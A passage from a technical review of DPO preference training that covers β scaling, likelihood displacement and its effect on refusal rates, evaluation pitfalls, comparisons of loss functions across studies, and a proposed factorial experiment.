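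Comparing runs with different β also requires dividing the logged reward difference by β. If the margin grows by 30, the logged difference is 3 at β = 0.1 and 0.3 at β = 0.01. Numerical precision also affects the reward difference. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, measured an average of 7.12 with the model's base weights stored in 4 bits and 2.95 with the same fine-tuning applied to 16-bit weights.

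When the policy starts as a copy of the reference, every pair should have a weight of 0.5 at the first step. Any other value means that the reference is the wrong model or that the two models are processing the text differently. Later, a weight below 0.5 means that the policy has moved toward the pair's label, and a weight above 0.5 means that it has moved away. Pairs that stay above 0.5 are worth reading, because training on other pairs is outweighing their labels.

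*LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) adjusts β at each training step to keep the weight near a target. This raised the length-controlled win rate from 19.2% to 22.7% for Llama-3-8B and from 17.2% to 22.1% for Qwen3-8B. The method calculates one weight from each batch's average margin, which is enough for adjusting β but can hide large differences between pairs. At β = 0.1, if one pair's margin has grown by 40 and another's has shrunk by 40, the average gives a weight of 0.5, while the pairs' actual weights are 0.018 and 0.982.

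### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall while the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one falls faster. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, distinguish three ways for a margin to grow. Here each has the same effect on the loss, with β = 0.1 and a policy that starts as a copy of the reference:

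| State of the policy | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −40 | −50 | 10 | 0.693 |
| Both fall | −45 | −75 | 30 | 0.127 |
| Only the rejected one falls | −40 | −70 | 30 | 0.127 |
| Both rise | −15 | −45 | 30 | 0.127 |

When both fall, the chosen response ends up about 148 times less probable than before, and the lost probability goes to other text. Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as occurring when training lowers the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

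A dip in the chosen responses' implicit reward partway through a run doesn't by itself meet this definition. *ACPO* (2026) describes a run on a model that accepts images, in which the chosen responses' reward rose, then fell to about +2, while the rejected responses' reward fell to −25. *ACPO* treats this as displacement, but a positive implicit reward means the chosen responses were still more probable than under the reference. An average can also hide displacement on individual pairs, so it helps to plot the change for every chosen response, as *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) does for 92,900 Reddit summaries.

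Some displacement, meaning a fall in the probability of the chosen responses, is normal. If supervised fine-tuning has already fitted the reference to these responses, their average log-probability can hardly rise further, and it falls as the policy moves away from the reference. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, win rates first improved as the chosen responses became less probable, and got worse only beyond a certain point.

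Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for signs of that point in models with 7 and 35 billion parameters by tracking the ten most probable next tokens. As the chosen response loses probability, the entropy over these tokens normally rises because the chosen token's lead is shrinking. If the entropy then falls, that is a warning sign that other tokens have taken over. The other warning sign is a drop in the ten tokens' combined probability, which makes the model more likely to pick odd tokens and, for example, switch languages mid-answer.

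### How similar pairs cause it

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several proposed causes of displacement, including limited model capacity, interference between training examples and similarity between the two responses. Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can occur without a large dataset or long responses. They trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer the one-word answer "No" to "Never", and the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose.

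A language model represents each token as a vector, and scores a token by taking the dot product of its vector and the model's current internal state. DPO moves that state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose the chosen token "No" is (−1, 1), the rejected token "Never" is (−2, 1), and a third token, "Yes", is (1, 1). A step in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (1, 0), changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −2 and "Yes" by +1. The score of "No" rises relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" rises relative to both. This example ignores changes to the token vectors, which also affect the scores.

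For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived the CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity). Let $H_c$ and $H_r$ be the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses:

$$\text{CHES}=H_c\cdot H_r-\|H_c\|^2$$

"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" tests the CHES score, which measures how similar a model's hidden embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses are. Three models were trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The higher a group's score, the more its chosen responses fell in probability, while those in low-scoring groups became more probable. Similarity in wording between the two responses did not predict the drop. Calculating the score takes one pass over the dataset and no training.

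Pairs whose two responses differ too much may also cause trouble. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a squeezing effect, in which DPO moves probability from nearly all responses to the one the model already favours. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces this effect to rejected responses that are already easy to tell apart from good ones. Recording the log-probabilities of rejected responses before training will identify those that the policy would almost never write.

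### Refusals of harmful requests

Razin and colleagues also tested how displacement affects safety training. Two models that already refused most unsafe requests each wrote two responses per request. When one response was a refusal and the other a harmful answer, a judge model's labels always favoured the refusal. In over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, so another model chose between them. DPO on these pairs nevertheless lowered the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8% and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%.

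Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but above that, refusals fell again. Adding an SFT term on the chosen response also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. The comparison doesn't include a random 5% of the pairs, so some of the protection could have come from training on less data.

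This result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that models learn safety well from their own responses. The starting models may explain the difference. A model that already refuses most requests produces many pairs of near-identical refusals, while a less cautious model more often produces one refusal and one harmful answer.

### Suppressing the rejected response and preserving the chosen one

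Chen and colleagues work out when a small update lowers both responses. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, and let $a_c$ and $a_r$ be the strengths with which the loss pushes the chosen one up and the rejected one down. The two log-probabilities then change at rates of

$$a_c\|g_c\|^2-a_r\,g_c\cdot g_r\qquad\text{and}\qquad a_c\,g_c\cdot g_r-a_r\|g_r\|^2$$

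The product $g_c\cdot g_r$ of the chosen and rejected responses' gradients is usually positive, so pushing the rejected response down also pushes the chosen one down. DPO raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one with equal strengths, $a_c = a_r$. If the gradients have lengths 1 and 2 and a cosine similarity of 0.6, their product is 1.2. With both strengths at 1, the chosen response changes at a rate of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the rejected one at 1.2 − 4 = −2.8, so both fall. To lower only the rejected response, the ratio $a_c/a_r$ must be between 1.2 and 3.3. This range shrinks to a single point as the cosine approaches 1, which fits the finding that pairs of similar responses do the most damage.

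Their remedy, reward calibration, rescales the two pushes to keep the ratio near the middle of the range, 2 in this example. It added less than half an hour to an 11-hour run. With calibration, DPO's average over six benchmarks rose from 24.3 to 36.4 on Mistral-7B, but this gain is doubtful. The uncalibrated DPO model exactly matches a collapsed model trained with another loss on three benchmarks, yet it scored a normal 37.6% on GSM8K, where the collapsed model scored zero. An evaluation error could explain this. On Qwen2.5-7B, calibration raised DPO's average by only 0.5 points.

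Keeping the chosen response probable isn't enough to protect other skills. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B with length-normalised DPO and an SFT term, using eight random seeds. At least 96% of the growth in the margin came from rejected responses becoming less probable, while the chosen ones stayed close to their starting probability. Accuracy at extracting details from financial filings held at about 97%, but accuracy at sorting queries into five categories fell from 93.8% to 63.6%. The margin on held-out pairs nearly matched the margin on training pairs, so comparing them didn't reveal the loss either. No run omitted the SFT term, so we can't tell whether it reduced the damage.

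These remedies can also make results worse on difficult pairs. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, an SFT term and a loss designed to stop the chosen reward from falling each led to scores roughly half those of plain DPO.

### Faults in evaluation

The MPO experiments showed that the reward model used to select the pairs is a poor way to evaluate the trained model. A second reward model trained on different preference data is a better check, since two reward models trained on the same data may make the same errors.

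Judge models raise a similar problem. GPT-4 models both labelled UltraFeedback and judge AlpacaEval 2, so a policy could score higher partly by imitating a style they rate highly, and a length correction would not remove this effect. Using a judge from another developer is a simple test. Chen and colleagues report that DeepSeek V3.2 preferred their calibrated 2.8-billion-parameter model 70.6% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo 70.1%. This close agreement makes it unlikely that a quirk of one judge explains the result, but both judges could favour certain formatting, so a sample of human judgments is still useful.

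Rafailov and colleagues checked whether a policy had learned to write longer answers instead of better ones by regressing the implicit reward of its own answers on their length. Length explained more of the reward in small models than in large ones. Penalising length during training did not stop over-optimisation, so a policy that writes answers of normal length may still have exploited something else.

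Chat benchmarks can also miss losses in other skills, such as the earlier drops on GSM8K. Few responses to a mathematics problem are correct, so displaced probability is likely to go to a wrong one. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models at 13 values of β. For LLaMA-2-7B, the correlation between the preference margin and a logic score was −0.91, so choosing the run with the largest margin would have tended to select a low logic score. However, the logic score comes from only three questions. Pollanen also argues that Mistral-7B's best GSM8K result, at β = 0.02, hid a strong decline in logic. This example is weak, because the logic score there was −0.02, compared with −0.40 at the smallest β.

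A strict scoring program can produce the opposite error. Partway through Yuan's runs, extraction accuracy appeared to drop to 61.6%, but it was 98.8% once the program accepted "1" as well as "Item 1". Small test sets also make it hard to show that a skill has been retained. Yuan set a tolerance of five points in advance and required the whole confidence interval to fall within it. On a third task, writing structured commands, accuracy fell by 3.5 points, but the interval extended to a drop of 5.3 points, so Yuan could not conclude that the skill was intact.

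### Telling the causes apart

The logs can suggest a cause, but confirming it takes a rerun with only one thing changed. Each rerun should start from the SFT model, because continuing a damaged run with a new β isn't a fair test of that β. Pollanen found that 200 steps at β = 0.02 followed by 200 at β = 0.01 gave worse logic scores than 200 steps at β = 0.01 alone. A single rerun may also mislead, since final accuracy on the sorting task ranged from 48.8% to 76.9% across Yuan's eight runs, which differed only in their random seed.

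Retraining on the same pairs with a larger β shows whether the policy had moved too far from the reference. But for a length-normalised loss, Fan and colleagues show that a larger β also strengthens the updates from pairs the policy ranks wrongly. If some of those pairs are mislabelled, a larger β can make the result worse even though the policy stays closer to the reference.

To check the labels, a developer can use a second reward model to rescore the pairs whose weights stay above 0.5, along with a random sample of the same size. If the second model's scores contradict 45% of the labels in the high-weight group and 20% in the random sample, label errors are probably the cause. If they contradict about 20% in both, the high-weight pairs may just be difficult.

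| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Weights differ from 0.5 at the first step, although the policy should be a copy of the reference | Reference: wrong model or different text formatting | Compare both models' log-probabilities on one pair, which should match |
| Starting weights cluster near 0 and 1 with another model as reference | Reference: margins on a different scale from the policy's | Retrain with the SFT model as reference and search for β again |
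| Chosen responses lose probability and answers get worse | Data: similar pairs; or β too small | Retrain without the pairs with the highest CHES scores, and separately with a larger β |
| Many weights stay above 0.5 | Data: wrong labels | Rescore these pairs and a random sample with a second reward model |
| Loss nears zero within a few steps | Data: a cue that reveals the author; or β too large | Try to predict the label from length and formatting alone, then retrain with a smaller β |
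| Answers become much longer | β too small; or data: chosen responses usually longer | Retrain with a larger β, and separately on pairs of matched length |
| Reward score rises but an independent judge finds no gain | Data: errors in the reward model that chose the pairs | Relabel the pairs with a second reward model and retrain |
| Chat win rate rises but another skill declines | Data: too few pairs for that skill; or β too small | Rule out scoring errors, then retrain with added pairs, and separately with a larger β |

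## Data, reference model or loss function: comparing the size of their effects

Developers can rerun training only a limited number of times, so it helps to know whether the data, the reference model or the loss function usually changes the result most. Most studies vary only one of these, and each uses its own models and benchmarks. The few broader comparisons reach different conclusions about how much the loss function matters, partly because only some of them tuned each loss.

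### An early comparison of data and algorithms

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model derived from Llama 2, on each of 14 public preference datasets. They then kept the best dataset, switched to PPO, and tried a larger reward model and extra prompts. Their overall score averages six skill categories covering 11 benchmarks. The model is long out of date, so the relative sizes of the effects matter more than the scores.

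| Training | Overall score |
|---|---|
| SFT model | 56.8 |
| DPO, worst dataset (Chatbot Arena votes from 2024) | 51.5 |
| DPO, median dataset | 57.2 |
| DPO, best dataset (UltraFeedback) | 61.0 |
| PPO, UltraFeedback | 62.2 |
| The same, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of a 13-billion one | 62.8 |
| The same, with more mathematics and coding prompts | 62.4 |

Ivison and colleagues rank preference data first, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. The 9.5-point range between datasets exaggerates the effect of data relative to the algorithm, because it compares the best and worst of 14 datasets, while there were only two algorithms. Two datasets picked at random differ by 2.5 points on average, which is a fairer comparison. Switching from DPO to PPO added an average of 0.7 points over five datasets, and at most 1.2. Data therefore still had the larger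 effect, but by a factor of three or four rather than the thirteen that the full range suggests.

More than half of the 9.5 points comes from the drop in safety after training on the 2024 Chatbot Arena votes, which lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the site's volunteers prefer more toxic answers. If safety had held steady, the dataset would have scored about 57 overall, close to the median. This suggests that avoiding harmful data mattered as much as finding the best dataset.

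The datasets also differed in size, prompts, authors and labels, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered. A narrower comparison uses only UltraFeedback, which has an overall rating for each response and separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness. Choosing pairs by the average of the separate ratings gave 61.0, against 60.3 for the overall rating. Using the same ratings differently thus gained as much as PPO did on average. Ivison and colleagues conclude that good labels matter more than good responses. But better labels also lead to better chosen responses, so this needn't conflict with the later finding that the quality of chosen responses largely determines the result.

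The larger reward model helped mainly on GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. Adding mathematics and coding prompts lowered the overall score by 0.3 to 0.7 points with all four reward models tested. However, PPO on prompts from GSM8K's own training set raised accuracy on that benchmark to 62% with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. In Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, a co-author adds that the PPO models rambled despite high length-controlled AlpacaEval scores.

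Changing the starting model had a larger effect than anything done after choosing the dataset. With the same recipe, DPO on the newer and smaller Llama 3 8B reached 64.1, 3.1 points more than on Tülu 2 13B. That supports one half of Lambert's view, that the initial model matters more than the algorithm. However, PPO and DPO differ in much more than their loss, so this study provides little evidence about the many variants of DPO.

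### Twenty losses on the same pairs

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared those variants directly. Li had Qwen 2.5 models write their own preference pairs for the training problems in GSM8K, then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 variants, using five random seeds for each. A selection of the results on the 1,319 test problems:

| Loss | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
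|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5% | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

Testing 19 variants makes a false positive likely, so Li required a p-value below 0.0026, which is 0.05 divided by 19. By that standard, no variant beat DPO and only SimPO did worse. Li concludes that loss functions are "the wrong axis" to work on and estimates their effect at about 1 point, compared with 50 for model size, 10 for the type of training and 9 for generating new responses during training.

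The absence of a significant winner is weak evidence that the losses are equal. Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 point. With DPO's standard deviation of 2.3 and the strict threshold, the difference would have to be nearly 8 points for five seeds to give that chance. Detecting a 1-point difference equally reliably would take about 150 seeds per variant. Taken on its own, ORPO's gain of 4.1 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 7 points. The gain is probably inflated by luck, since it is the best of 19 results, but the experiment can't rule out that ORPO or DPOP is a few points better than DPO on this task.

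The ranking also doesn't compare losses with data, because every preference run at a given model size used the same pairs. Li supports the advice to invest in data with an analogy rather than a measurement. The analogy, which may be apt, is to image generators, where an earlier study found that most new losses did no better than the original.

The task was also narrow. The trained 1.5-billion-parameter models differed by only 0.5 points on MATH and on three general benchmarks. Li infers that the choice of algorithm matters only on the task the models were trained on. But on the general benchmarks, every trained model scored within 0.3 points of the untrained model, so no loss could have scored much better than the others there.

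### The seed fault

Li discovered partway through that the training code never passed the random seed to the component that shuffles the data. Runs with different seeds therefore saw the pairs in the same order and usually produced identical models. DPO, for instance, scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds in the main comparison. Li fixed the fault and reran SFT and four of the preference losses at 1.5 billion parameters:

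| Loss | Before the fix | After the fix (3 seeds) | In the 20-variant comparison (5 seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.2% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| IPO | 52.4% | 52.2% | 52.4% |
| KTO | 51.7% | 51.2% | 50.5% |
| SimPO | 43.4% | 38.7% | 38.2% |

It isn't clear whether the faulty or the corrected code produced the 20-variant results. According to an appendix, 12 of the 20 variants ended with identical losses on all five seeds. Identical models should give identical answers, because the evaluation used no random sampling, yet every variant has a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points. For DPO and SimPO, the two losses that the fix changed most, the variant means are close to those of the corrected runs and far from those of the faulty ones. The most likely explanation is that Li repeated the variant runs after the fix and left an old description in the appendix. The results stand if this is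 right; otherwise, the spreads have no known source and the p-values are meaningless. Li reports separate reruns for only four of the 20 losses, so the results for the other 16 depend on this guess.

The fault also affects the estimate of 1 point for the loss function. DPO, IPO and KTO differed by at most 1.2 points at this size before the fix, and by 3.2 points after it. In the reruns, all three IPO models beat all three DPO models, and a t-test on the difference gives a p-value of about 0.01. Three runs of each are too few to recommend IPO, but the corrected data suggest that the effect of the loss function is larger than 1 point.

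### SimPO's settings and its recovery at 7 billion parameters

Li used β = 0.1 for both DPO and SimPO and described the variants' settings as their published defaults. SimPO's β works on a different scale and is usually set between 2 and 2.5. Li also set SimPO's target margin γ to 0.5. With these settings, a pair meets the target only when the average log-probability per token is at least 5 higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one, which makes the chosen response's typical token about 150 times as probable. With the ratio of γ to β that SimPO's developers recommend, a difference of 0.5 is enough, which makes the typical token about 1.6 times as probable.

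As a result, Li's SimPO kept pushing strongly apart the responses in pairs that it already ranked correctly, with no reference model to limit this. When the difference per token has reached 1, a pair's weight is still 0.60 under Li's settings, whereas it would be 0.22 at β = 2.5 and γ = 1.25. The 11.5-point deficit is a result for Li's settings and cannot be generalised to SimPO as a whole.

The same settings gave the opposite result on a 7-billion-parameter model, where SimPO came first with 85.8%, ahead of DPO at 83.9% and SFT at 76.4%. Li takes this as proof that rankings of algorithms reverse with scale. But these figures count an answer only if it appears in the required format. Li also reports a more flexible scoring, and there the order changes:

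| Training, 7 billion parameters | Required format | Flexible scoring |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SFT | 76.4% | 80.3% |

Under flexible scoring, SimPO trails DPO by 4 points and barely beats SFT. Li takes SimPO's higher score in the first column as a sign of very good formatting. The model may instead have kept writing after giving its answer, which could lower its flexible score because that method normally takes the last number in the text. Either way, the reversal reflects the layout of the answers more than the quality of the reasoning. Li didn't rerun the 7-billion-parameter models after fixing the seeds, so their ranking also comes from a single order of the data.

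Format also distorts the 50-point estimate for the effect of scale. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.9% with flexible scoring but 10.7% when it had to use the required format, which was lower than the 0.5-billion-parameter model's score.

### Comparisons that tuned each loss

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, gave eight losses a fairer trial. They searched at least six values of β for each loss, usually with three or four learning rates, and started every run from an SFT model. The chat models trained on UltraFeedback, and the mathematics score averages six benchmarks:

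| Loss | Summaries preferred, Llama 3B | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 7B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 35.6% | 2.6% | 22.2% | 24.0% |
| DPO | 91.2% | 19.0% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| IPO | 91.4% | 19.1% | 30.0% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | 91.6% | 21.5% | 28.9% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | 90.2% | 20.9% | 29.7% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | 92.6% | 17.3% | 28.4% | 30.8% |
| NCA | 91.8% | 15.1% | 28.6% | 30.8% |
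| Cal-DPO | 91.4% | 15.2% | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | 87.2% | 13.5% | 29.0% | 30.8% |

Each of the eight losses delivered most of the available gain. On mathematics with the 14-billion-parameter model, preference training added between 6.8 and 8.8 points, a difference of 2 points between the worst loss and the best. With tuning, SimPO trailed DPO by 1.3 points on both Qwen models. On GSM8K alone, it trailed by 4.0 points at 7 billion parameters and 1.5 at 14 billion, far less than the 11.5 points in Li's comparison. SimPO's best β for mathematics was 20, the highest value tried and 200 times Li's. DPO's best was 0.1 or 0.05, so Li's shared setting suited DPO, the baseline. Li's model was also smaller, so the settings may not explain the whole difference.

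The clearest difference is between the first four losses and the last four. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, meaning they depend only on the difference between the scores of the two responses. The others are pointwise, meaning they push the chosen score up and the rejected score down separately. On Arena-Hard, the pairwise losses averaged 20.1% and the pointwise losses 15.3%, and every pairwise loss scored higher than every pointwise one. Gorbatovski and colleagues calculate that a split this clean would occur in 1 of 70 random groupings. The split also appeared on Mistral-7B, but not on the 3-billion-parameter models.

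Suppose a model gives the chosen response a score of 4 and the rejected one a score of 2. A pairwise loss uses only the lead of 2 and assigns the pair a weight of 0.12. ASFT, the simplest pointwise loss, also penalises a rejected score for being positive, so it pushes that response down with a weight of 0.88 even though the ranking is already right. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that such corrections use up capacity that harder pairs need. This would matter least when a task is so easy that capacity is plentiful, or so hard that the model can't make the corrections anyway, and their results fit that pattern. Their direct evidence for the explanation comes from tiny artificial networks.

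Tuning often mattered as much as the choice of loss. The original forms of ORPO and ASFT have no β, which is equivalent to β = 1. Adding and tuning β raised the length-controlled win rate on Llama 8B by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. A single term in a loss can matter too. Starting from an SFT model, ORPO scored 13.4% with its built-in SFT term and 24.1% without it, compared with 23.4% for DPO. ORPO may therefore have done worse than DPO in the comparison by Meng and colleagues because of that term rather than its odds ratio.

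*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2025) finds that DPO, SimPO and a length-normalised DPO perform about equally well at their best settings. The length-normalised version was more stable when the settings changed, which is useful to a developer who can't run a full hyperparameter search.

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, ran the largest search, with more than 3,500 training runs on 17 algorithms. They tried three values for each of three settings per algorithm, all on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma then compared the results with the SFT model on 200 prompts per task. These are some of the win rates:

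| Algorithm | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| GPO | 64% | 49% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| SLiC | 48% | 52% |

DPO and IPO tied on summaries but differed by 18 points on dialogue, far more than chance would explain, so the effect of the loss here depended heavily on the task. The result doesn't carry over directly to ordinary DPO, because Spangher and colleagues used an online version that collects new preferences during training. They also tried only three values per setting and may have missed IPO's best one. The judge was right only about 70% of the time. If its errors were random, they would shrink a true difference of 10 points to about 4, so some of the smaller differences may be larger than they look.

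### DPO and SimPO in four settings

The best case for the loss comes from the baselines in the Pre-DPO study. Pan and colleagues tuned DPO and SimPO separately on four starting models, and switching from DPO to SimPO had these effects:

| Starting model | Preference pairs | Change in length-controlled win rate | Change on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B (SFT) | UltraFeedback | +2.6 | +1.1 |
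| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Its own responses | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (SFT) | UltraFeedback | +9.9 | +5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Its own responses | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A gain of 9.9 points is substantial. The four changes average +2.4 points, but this describes none of the settings well. SimPO helped both SFT models and neither instruct model, but the data also differed between the two types of model, so either the data or the model type could explain the result.

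Pan and colleagues suspect that the data is responsible. In UltraFeedback, the shorter response in a pair is on average 47% shorter than the longer one, compared with 30% in the pairs written by the Llama instruct model and 22% in those written by the Qwen instruct model. SimPO's length normalisation has less to correct when the lengths are similar. However, Meng and colleagues found that SimPO beat DPO by 4.4 and 5.3 points on two older instruct models trained on pairs built in much the same way. Training the Qwen SFT model on its own responses, once with each loss, would show whether the data or the starting model is responsible.

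### Effect sizes side by side

The next table collects the main measurements, including several from earlier sections. Where a study tuned β for each option, the table compares each option's best result.

| Change | Study | Model and data | Measure | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen quality: better chosen responses, similar gap | Pan, Cai and colleagues | Tulu-3-8B-SFT, UltraFeedback | Length-controlled win rate | +7.1 and +8.7 |
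| Gap: worse rejected responses, same chosen ones | Pan, Cai and colleagues | Tulu-3-8B-SFT, UltraFeedback | Length-controlled win rate | +0.8 and +1.4 |
| β: from 0.1 to the best value | Liu and colleagues | Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-7B, UltraFeedback | Length-controlled win rate | +2.2 and +1.1 |
| Reference: from the SFT model to a stronger model | Liu and colleagues | Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-7B, UltraFeedback | Length-controlled win rate | −2.6 to +4.0 |
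| Reference: removed, nothing in its place | Liu and colleagues | Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | Length-controlled win rate | −3.4 |
| Reference: from the SFT model to a DPO-trained copy | Pan and colleagues | Four Llama and Qwen models, UltraFeedback or own responses | Length-controlled win rate | +1.1 to +3.0 |
| Loss: from DPO to SimPO | Pan and colleagues | The same four models and datasets | Length-controlled win rate | −2.5 to +9.9 |
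| Loss: from DPO to seven others | Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | Arena-Hard win rate | −5.5 to +2.5 |
| Loss: from DPO to 19 others, without tuning | Li | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, own responses to GSM8K problems | GSM8K accuracy | −11.5 to +4.1 |

Rows can be compared only within a study that kept the model, the data source and the measure the same. Besides the earlier comparison between chosen quality and the gap, this allows two comparisons between the choice of reference model and tuning β. For Mistral-7B, the best reference improved results more than tuning β did. For Tulu-2-7B, the better of the two outside references improved results slightly less than tuning β, and the other made them worse.

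The Pre-DPO study also compares the effects of the reference model and the loss. Ignoring the direction of each change, switching the loss to SimPO changed the win rate by 3.9 points on average, and switching the reference model changed it by 2.2. The loss has the larger average effect only because of the Qwen SFT model, without which the averages are 1.9 points for the loss and 2.0 for the reference model.

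None of these comparisons measures the effect of data against that of the loss function. The chosen-quality rows and the SimPO row use the same measure, but on different models with different starting scores. Starting scores matter because a four-point gain from 10% to 14% raises the odds of winning by 47%, while one from 50% to 54% raises them by 17%.

The changes also have different starting points. The chosen-quality figures measure the gain from moving from deliberately poor responses to good ones. A developer who already trains on UltraFeedback's best responses can't gain those 8 points again. The SimPO figures start from well-tuned DPO on ordinary data, so they measure an improvement that is still available to that developer. Poor data can therefore do the most harm, even though changing the loss offers the larger remaining gain.

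### A factorial experiment

To compare the choices properly, researchers would have to vary them together on the same models. A full factorial design trains one model for every combination of options, so it measures each effect and also shows whether one depends on another. Because SimPO both drops the reference and normalises for length, the design should vary these separately:

| Factor | Options |
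|---|---|
| Chosen response | The best of five, or one of middling quality |
| Reward gap | About 1.5 or about 3.5, set by the choice of rejected response |
| Log-probabilities in the loss | Summed over the response, or averaged per token |
| Reference | None, the SFT model, or a copy already trained on the same pairs |

These options make 24 combinations. With summed log-probabilities and the SFT model as reference, the loss is ordinary DPO. With averaged log-probabilities and no reference, the loss is SimPO except for the target margin, which researchers can tune along with β. All 24 should use the same prompts and number of pairs. The same mix of models should write the chosen and rejected responses, which should be similar in length.

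Researchers would have to tune β separately for each combination. They would try 15 settings of β and the learning rate and pick the one that performs best on prompts not used in the final test. They would then train five models with the best setting and five with a fixed default, each with a different, verified seed. The difference between the groups is the effect of tuning.

That comes to 25 runs per combination and 600 for each starting model. The comparison needs at least two starting models, one SFT and one instruct, from the same family and trained on the same pairs, to distinguish between the two explanations for SimPO's mixed results. Gorbatovski and colleagues needed three to six hours on eight A100 GPUs for each configuration, so 1,200 runs would take roughly two to four times the 651 GPU-days of their whole study. Models with 3 billion parameters would need less compute, but the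 differences between losses were hard to see at that size.

This design yields more information per seed than Li's did, because each two-option factor splits the 120 tuned models for a starting model into two groups of 60. If results vary between seeds by about 2 points, groups of this size are large enough to detect an effect of 1 point, or a difference of 2 points between a factor's effects under two conditions. Every model should be tested on a chat benchmark with a judge that was not used for labelling, and on a mathematics test scored with both strict and flexible matching.

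Lambert's view would be supported if the quality of the chosen responses had a clearly larger effect than either length normalisation or the choice of reference model, on both starting models and with β tuned throughout. If the loss mattered more with middling responses than with good ones, better data would partly make up for a poor loss. If the order of the effects changed between the SFT and instruct models, there would be no general ranking, and developers would have to run small versions of the comparison on their own model.
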